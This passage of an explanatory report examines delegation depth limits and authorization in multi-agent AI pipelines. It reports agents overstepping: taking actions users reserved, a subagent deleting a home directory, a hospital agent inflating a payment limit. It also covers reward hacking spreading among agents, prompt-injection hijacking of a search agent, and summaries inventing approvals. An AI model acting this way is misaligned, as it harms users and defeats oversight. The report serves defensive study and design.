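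Ten days later, Anthropic added a limit of 200 subagents per session "to stop runaway delegation loops". The existing five-level limit couldn't stop a main conversation from starting subagents one after another at depth 1. The same release limited each session to 200 web searches to stop search loops, which can also happen without nesting.

On 21 July Anthropic went further and turned nesting off by default. It also introduced the limit of 20 subagents at once, so that a single message couldn't start an unlimited number in the background. Users could already set a maximum budget in dollars, but reaching it didn't stop background subagents. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*, a copy of the release notes, says that Claude Code now halts them when the budget is reached and refuses to start new ones.

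Three days later, Anthropic restored nesting, with a default of three layers. It gave no reason in its notes for turning nesting off or restoring it. The new limit on running agents may have made deeper nesting seem safe enough. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5 on the day it restored nesting, and may have expected the new model to delegate more sensibly.

In early August, Anthropic (2026) removed the limit of 200 subagents, about three weeks after introducing it, so that long-running sessions could keep starting new subagents. It kept the limits on depth and on the number of agents running at once. Setting a limit on the total, like setting a tight depth limit, requires someone to predict how much honest work a session will involve. A limit on agents running at once doesn't depend on how long the session lasts.

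Anthropic's notes are good evidence that agents can nest without limit when nothing stops them, since Anthropic had to fix that problem in its own software. They are weaker evidence about what the limit should be. They don't report how deep the chains went, how many users the chains affected or what they cost. Anthropic changed the limit from five layers to one and then to three, which looks more like trial and error than a measurement of what tasks need.

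### Codex and the cost of another layer

In May 2026, OpenAI's Codex had a lower default depth limit of 1, so the main session could start agents but those agents couldn't start others. OpenAI advised users to keep this default unless they needed agents to delegate repeatedly. It warned that a higher limit could turn a broad instruction to delegate into "repeated fan-out", which would use more tokens, take longer and put more load on the user's machine. The limit on open threads would still apply, but OpenAI noted that it wouldn't prevent the extra resource use from deeper nesting or make it easier to predict.

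For example, suppose a user tells Codex to start one agent for each of six points in a code review. At a depth of 1, there are six agents. If each of them applies the instruction to its own part and starts six more, there are 42. With six threads allowed at once, the 42 agents would have to take turns, but the user would still pay for all of them.

Codex had a hard-coded depth limit until a code change, *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)*, turned it into a user setting with a minimum of 1.

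The setting may no longer exist. A Chinese-language version of OpenAI's documentation, as of September 2026, lists a limit on open threads but no depth setting. It isn't clear whether OpenAI removed the depth limit, made its value fixed again or only stopped documenting it. In May, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked, but by September it could also do so because of instructions in a project's files. In ChatGPT Work, a related OpenAI product, the model could delegate without any request at its highest setting, Ultra.

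OpenAI and Anthropic both say their depth limits are meant to control cost and runaway work. This is closer to the reasoning behind the IP hop limit than to the concern in SPKI about how far a permission might spread. But a very high limit, like IP's, wouldn't work for agent frameworks, because an extra layer of agents can multiply the cost even if nothing loops.

A framework's depth limit does not restrict what each agent may do. Claude Code subagents inherit most of the main conversation's tools unless the user restricts them, and Codex subagents inherit the main session's sandbox policy, which controls what they can reach on the user's machine. An agent at depth 3 may therefore have nearly the same access as one at depth 1.

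### When a chain leaves the framework

A framework can enforce all these limits because it decides whether to start the next agent. Users can usually raise these limits, which makes sense when the main risk is to their own bill and computer. OpenClaw applies a new depth limit to sessions that are already running, so their agents gain or lose the tools for spawning other agents.

A setting on Alice's computer doesn't protect the airline, because the airline can't see the setting or check whether her software obeyed it. The airline could enforce a limit on the chain only if it received the number in a form it could verify, such as the depth claims in the 2026 drafts.

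The count can also restart whenever a task moves to another organisation. Suppose three companies each run a framework with a depth limit of 3. Alice's orchestrator starts at depth 0 in the first, and the task passes down to an agent at depth 3. That agent calls the second company's agent, which is the main agent in its own session and so starts at depth 0 again. If the task goes down three layers there, crosses to the third company and goes down three more, it has made

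3 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 11

hops. Every framework has enforced its limit correctly, and none has recorded a depth above 3.

Something similar could happen on a single machine. Many coding agents can run commands, and a command can start Claude Code, so an agent without the Agent tool might try to start a separate session with its own depth count. A user who wants a firm limit therefore has to restrict which commands the agent may run, as well as withhold the tool.

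Since May 2026, each request that a Claude Code subagent sends to the model has included an identifier for that subagent and another for its parent. A company that routes these requests through its own gateway could use the identifiers to reconstruct the tree and measure its depth. But the airline wouldn't receive the identifiers with a booking, because they accompany requests to the model.

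## Which failures in an agent pipeline would a depth limit stop?

Of six failures that can affect an agent pipeline, a depth limit reliably stops only endless nesting. It restricts what a compromised agent can pass on, and it may reduce the harm when instructions get lost between agents. It does little about wide fan-out, and nothing about too much authority at the first hop or a hop that leaves no record.

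### Endless nesting

If each task carries a count of its delegations, a depth limit stops endless nesting, including loops among the same few agents. Anthropic had to fix endless nesting in Claude Code. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, let agents of equal rank pass tasks to one another but capped each run at six handoffs.

A low limit may also block useful work. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes agents trained to give parts of a task to new copies of themselves. It reports gains at depths greater than one, which earlier work had struggled to achieve. A limit of one hop would prevent those gains.

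### A compromised agent that delegates onward

Suppose hidden instructions on a web page have taken over Alice's search agent, which may spend up to €400 on flights. If its remaining count is 1, it can still delegate to any number of malicious agents.

The attacker gains no new authority this way, because each token allows no more than the search agent could already do. But an accomplice with its own token and key can keep buying after Alice's software shuts down the search agent, until the token expires or someone revokes it. A depth limit of zero prevents that, although the attacker could still lend out the search agent's key, as SPKI's designers knew.

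A compromised agent may do more harm by changing the authority it passes on. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a test system for health insurance claims, in which a client's request goes through a patient agent and a hospital agent to an insurance agent. Every component that created or checked the proof of authorisation used the same secret key. In one test, the hospital agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000 and used the shared key to produce matching proof, which the system accepted.

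That chain had the expected parties in the expected order, so a depth limit would not have helped. The designs by Li and colleagues and by Niyikiza avoid this weakness because each agent signs with its own key, and a later agent can't rewrite what an earlier one signed.

### Instructions lost between agents

Suppose Alice tells the orchestrator not to buy anything until she has seen the price. Each agent rewrites her instruction as text for the next, and the booking agent's token may allow a purchase whether or not the instruction arrives. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift. The restriction may still appear in a prompt or summary, but it no longer governs what the agents do.

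A simple model suggests that a depth limit should help. If each handoff keeps a constraint with probability *p*, and the handoffs are independent, the probability that it survives *k* handoffs is *p*ᵏ:

| Chance of surviving one handoff | After 3 handoffs | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula with a 3% loss per handoff, which gives a total loss of about 14% after five agents and 26% after ten. In this model, cutting a chain from ten handoffs to five helps about as much as reducing the loss per handoff from 2% to 1%.

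The model assumes that every handoff is equally risky and that one doesn't affect the next, but neither assumption is safe. The first agent has to turn Alice's own words into a task description, while later agents may only have to copy it. If every agent runs the same language model, they may all make the same mistake. Once "don't buy" has become "check with Alice if possible", the next agent has less reason to keep the instruction. But an agent that can read Alice's original request may restore it.

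The message one agent passes to another can also affect accuracy. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) kept the stages of a pipeline the same, changed the message between two of them, and found accuracy losses of up to 40 percentage points.

### Copying a message six times

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested whether agents could copy information accurately. Each message contained twelve facts, including names, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions. Six agents rewrote it in turn, and each saw only the previous version. Zeng tried five formats, from free prose to JSON.

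With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts remained after all six handoffs in every format. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, 61% to 82% remained, depending on the format.

The small model's results show that the independence assumption can be very misleading. When the model wrote in JSON, 80% of the facts survived the first handoff. Repeating that loss six times would leave 26%, but about 75% survived all six handoffs, because most of the loss occurred when the model first converted the prose into JSON. When it wrote prose with an instruction to keep every fact, 96% survived the first handoff and 82% survived all six, close to the 79% predicted by the independence assumption.

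Mistakes also tended to persist. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway along a chain, the error was still there three handoffs later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format.

These results may be better than an ordinary pipeline would achieve, because Zeng told every agent to pass on the complete message. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling agents to be accurate can inflate how much they retain. Zeng cites an earlier study by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests the results differ because those agents had to transform the information. Zeng's agents also didn't have to act on the prohibitions, so the experiment can't show whether they would have obeyed them.

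### Agents that had to stop short

Xu and colleagues gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user asked for some work but reserved certain actions. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter but not fax it. The agents had the tools for both, and nobody attacked them or gave them misleading instructions.

A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, averaged over five models. Xu and colleagues also tried trees of supervisors, in which each supervisor had two agents below it and the agents at the bottom did the work. The table gives averages for the same five models, with the last column calculated from the published counts of tool calls:

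| Levels in the tree | Tool calls per task | Tasks completed | Tasks where the constraint was lost | Tasks with a reserved action | Reserved actions per 100 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 93.9% | 14.7% | 2.7% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 33 | 98.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 69 | 98.6% | 12.9% | 19.8% | 1.1 |

Reserved actions became more common with depth, but loss of the constraint did not. Even in the three-level trees, 72% of losses happened at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. If each of three handoffs had an independent 2% chance of losing the constraint, about 34% of losses would happen at the first handoff.

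The deeper trees also had more agents, which made more tool calls and so had more chances to overstep. Per call, reserved actions were about twice as common with two levels as with one, but hardly more common with three. Xu and colleagues therefore don't attribute the increase to depth alone.

The case for a limit is still fairly good for someone choosing between these trees, whatever the cause. Going from three levels to two cut the share of tasks with a reserved action from 19.8% to 11.7%, while the completion rate fell by only half a percentage point. Going down to one level cut the share to 2.7%, but the completion rate fell by another four points.

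The choice of model mattered at least as much. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role in the trees, agents took a reserved action in 1.0% of tasks. When Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, they did so in 24.9%. The all-Sol trees lost the restriction nearly as often, but Sol usually avoided the reserved action even when no agent had passed the restriction on.

### When a requirement becomes advice

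*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent finds that a document lacks a required security approval. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the next agent asks to send the document.

Sun and colleagues compared five ways of handing over such a requirement, with 48 trials of each. An unchanged copy always preserved it. A light summary weakened or lost it in 25% of trials, and a normal handoff did so in every trial. Two versions that simulated several handoffs also weakened it every time, but the measure could not show any further loss because the normal handoff had already reached 100%.

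Forbidden actions occurred in 83% and 79% of trials with the simulated chains, compared with 54% with a normal handoff. But Sun and colleagues changed the wording and format along with the number of handoffs, so the extra handoffs may not have caused the increase.

A summary can also include a permission that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the summaries that an agent writes to replace most of its history during a long task. Two models added authorisations to 0.1% and 1.3% of their summaries that the record didn't support. In an unplanned analysis, replacing the false approvals with neutral text cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs.

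A depth limit wouldn't count these summaries, because the agent hasn't delegated to anyone. Keeping more work in one agent therefore doesn't remove the problem and may make such summaries more frequent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the trade-off between the errors a single agent makes as its working text grows and what a new agent loses by starting from a summary.

No published experiment seems to have changed only the number of handoffs and measured whether a constraint still governs the last agent's actions. Zeng comes closest to isolating the number of handoffs, and Xu and colleagues come closest to measuring whether the constraint still governs behaviour. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of eight agents, but measured how much useful knowledge they passed on. The eighth agent typically did about as well as a single agent with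 a memory on its fourth attempt.

### Wide fan-out

A depth limit lets an orchestrator start hundreds of agents directly below it. Those agents can then influence one another without delegating anything.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in programming agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each problem had one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault.

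In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the round after the planted agent first cheated, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

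The comparison between neighbours doesn't prove that one agent's cheating caused another's, since agents in the same network may have found the same problem hard. Vaid's smaller experiments are stronger evidence because they controlled what each agent saw. With one model, showing an accepted cheat in the team's shared record raised cheating from 44% to 96%. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

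None of this shows what happens as a delegation chain gets longer. The neighbours were peers, so a cheat that spread through four of them had not passed down four levels of delegation. If one orchestrator had started all 256 agents, all of them would have been at depth 1, and a depth limit of 1 would have allowed the whole network.

Controlling what the agents see would probably help more than a depth limit. Warnings from the planted honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%. Rejecting a cheat but leaving it visible to other agents helped less. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

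Adding agents doesn't always make failures more common. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks of two, four and eight equal agents all took reserved actions in less than 1% of tasks.

### Too much authority at the first hop

In July 2026, a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. Xu and colleagues report that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

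A depth limit of zero would have stopped the subagent from starting, but the main agent could have run the same command if it had the same access. Likewise, if Alice gives the orchestrator unlimited use of her card when it needs only €900, no limit on later hops will correct her mistake. She or the authorization server has to narrow the first grant. A low depth limit can make this failure worse, because an agent that can't delegate has to use its own broad token.

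### Hops that leave no record

Suppose the search agent has a remaining count of 0, and an unknown agent sends it a message asking it to buy a seat. The search agent makes the purchase with its own token. The airline receives a valid request from an agent at depth 1, although the unknown agent chose the purchase. Proof of possession doesn't help, because the search agent holds the right key and signs the request itself.

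The sender may also get something it couldn't have obtained directly or through a proper delegation, because the search agent acts on the request with its own standing authority. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy. Niyikiza proposes that agents act only under the token that came with the task, so that the sender's own authority limits what they can do.

The user can also disappear from the record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a subagent that calls a tool with a credential identifying the software it runs in but not the person it works for, so the tool can't connect the request to anything the user authorised.

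Better logging can reveal some of these cases afterwards. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes that each delegation record point to the one above it. Software could then flag an agent that starts using a new kind of resource when nobody has widened its authority. But the unknown agent's message wouldn't create a delegation record, so the log might show an unusual purchase without showing who asked for it.

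### What the alternatives cover

Each of the main alternatives to a depth limit covers a different set of failures:

| Failure | Attenuation | Short lifetimes | Permitted delegates | Human approval | Budget on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless nesting | No | Only if later tokens can't outlast the first | Only if the list allows no loops | If a person approves each hop | Yes |
| Compromised agent delegates onward | Limits what it passes on | Limits how long | Limits to whom | If the person spots it | Limits to how many |
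| Lost instructions | Only those written as permissions | No | No | For the actions it covers | No |
| Wide fan-out | Limits each agent, not the number | No | Limits who, and sometimes how many | If a person approves each agent | Yes |
| Too much authority at the first hop | No | Limits how long | No | For the actions it covers | No |
| Unrecorded hop | Limits what the relaying agent can do | Limits how long | No | For the actions it covers | No |

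### Attenuation without a depth field

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, enforce attenuation without counting hops. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message to produce a short code that nobody can forge without the key. Each new restriction produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

```
code 0 = HMAC(secret key, token identifier)
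code 1 = HMAC(code 0, first restriction)
code 2 = HMAC(code 1, second restriction)
```

If the search agent holds code 1, it can add a restriction such as "one seat, at most €310", calculate code 2 and give the booking agent only code 2. To remove that restriction, the booking agent would need code 1, which it can't work out from code 2. The airline knows the secret key, so it can recalculate the codes in order and check every restriction.

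The token's authority can only shrink, so a chain of a hundred agents can do no more than the first token allowed. But the number of restrictions doesn't show how many agents have held the token, because an agent can add three restrictions for its own use or pass the token on without adding any. Niyikiza also points out that macaroons have no proof of possession, so anyone who has a copy of one can use it.

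Macaroons have the same weakness as the insurance system that Donno and colleagues tested, because they too rely on a shared secret key. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures instead, so the airline can check a token without being able to make one. Biscuit expresses its restrictions in a logic language, so the verifier needs software that can evaluate them.

Attenuation works only as well as the agents' choices about what to pass on. Xu and colleagues tested a version in which a policy listed which tools an agent could use immediately, which needed approval and which were forbidden. Agents could propose tighter rules at each handoff, and ordinary code stopped them from loosening any.

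Reserved actions almost disappeared, but the agents also restricted tools that later agents needed. In the worst cases, the policy blocked 54.5% of the necessary tool calls, and the task completion rate fell by 36.3 percentage points. Agents near the top couldn't predict what the agents below them would need, much as SPKI's designers couldn't predict how many levels a chain would need.

### Short lifetimes

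Amazon Web Services (AWS) limits delegation by time. A program on AWS can work under a role, which is a set of permissions, and use its temporary credentials for that role to get credentials for another, which AWS calls role chaining. AWS limits each session obtained this way to one hour, even if the role otherwise allows sessions of up to 12 hours.

The one-hour cap applies to each session, not to the whole chain. If two roles are allowed to assume each other, a program could switch between them before each session expires and keep its access indefinitely.

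The token designs by Asor and Niyikiza prevent this because a token can't outlast its parent. If Alice's first token lasts an hour, every token derived from it expires within that hour, however many hops there are. If each delegation took ten seconds, agents could still make 360 hops in that time. Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for tokens at the end of a chain, but even that may be too long to stop a payment or a deletion.

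### Lists of permitted delegates

A list of permitted delegates can exclude an unknown agent, which a depth limit can't. Like Kerberos's target lists, it can also limit the length of a chain if it allows no loops. It works better for a pipeline whose members rarely change than for one whose agents find one another during a task. Dissanayaka raised this problem with `may_act`.

Checking the participants isn't enough by itself. Donno and colleagues' system had a fixed list of parties and rejected 14 of 15 simulated attacks. It accepted the other one in a test of the list check alone. That attack added the right to approve reimbursements to the permissions the patient agent had passed to the hospital agent. The check covered who was in the chain and where it ended, but not whether the permissions had grown.

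How much of the history a check covers also matters. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) put agents under increasing pressure to delegate in ways that a policy forbade. The agents broke the policy in 22 of 384 trials when a software guard made only a local check. There were no violations when the guard also checked provenance, meaning where something had come from. But there were also none when the agents' instructions included written rules, so a software check isn't automatically better than a clear instruction.

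### Human approval at chosen steps

If the airline's server or Alice's own software asks her before any payment, it matters much less whether the agents passed on her instruction accurately. The question has to reach her directly and state the seat and price, because an agent's summary could contain the same mistakes as the handoffs.

Xu and colleagues tested a version of this in which a separate program, outside the chain of agents, kept a policy based on the user's original request. Before each tool call, the program allowed the call, blocked it or required the user's confirmation. This reduced reserved actions with every model and lowered the overall share of completed tasks by only 1.6 percentage points.

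No real users took part, so Xu and colleagues calculated the results for a user who approves every request and for one who refuses every request. With the DeepSeek model, agents took reserved actions in 9.5% of tasks without the check, 5.1% with the approving user and 0.02% with the refusing user. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether people read what they approve, and frequent requests may make them less careful.

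Human approval also leaves the faulty handoff in place. When Sun and colleagues replayed the same damaged handoffs with an instruction to request human approval, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to none, but another agent that used those handoffs without the instruction could still take a forbidden action. Restoring the full requirement in the handoff text also eliminated forbidden actions, and it corrected the record for later agents.

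### A budget on the total number of agents

A cap on the total number of agents, like the limit of 200 that Anthropic briefly set in Claude Code, stops both endless nesting and unlimited fan-out. A cap of 20 agents is also easier to explain to a user than a depth limit of 3.

A budget is hard to enforce with tokens that agents make offline, though, because nobody counts the agents across all the branches. Suppose the orchestrator's token allows 20 agents in total. The orchestrator could write a budget of 19 into the search agent's token and another 19 into a hotel agent's. The airline and the hotel would each see a valid chain, and neither would know that the orchestrator had used its budget twice. A remaining count doesn't have this problem, because the same number can apply to every branch.

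Budgets can also cut off useful work. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a run of 554 worker agents, each with a step limit. Just over half stopped exactly at the limit. Passing on results was optional, and 98 workers passed on nothing, which the system could mistake for having found nothing. An agent that runs out of budget should therefore report that it stopped early, whether the budget counts steps or agents.

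### Who is responsible

Alice may also want a short chain so that someone can answer for each decision. A 2026 Google DeepMind paper on AI delegation, by Tomašev and colleagues, supports clear terms and limits at every hop, however many hops there are. In Niyikiza's summary, they argue that each delegation should explicitly transfer authority, responsibility and trust, and should limit what the recipient may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that they see delegation as a change in authority and not just a way of routing work.

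South and colleagues (2025) proposed a system of authenticated delegation that lets others verify that a person authorised an agent and later audit what the agent did. Donno and colleagues compared several such systems and judged that this one establishes the original authority but only partly supports chains of several hops.

*AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth handles one hop well, but that an agent three hops down could cause harm that nobody can trace to a responsible person. Until systems can prove who authorised what at every hop, a limit of one or two hops would make tracing easier. But if the booking agent impersonates Alice, the airline may be unable to tell who bought the seat even after one hop. A chain of six hops could still identify every agent involved if it were signed.
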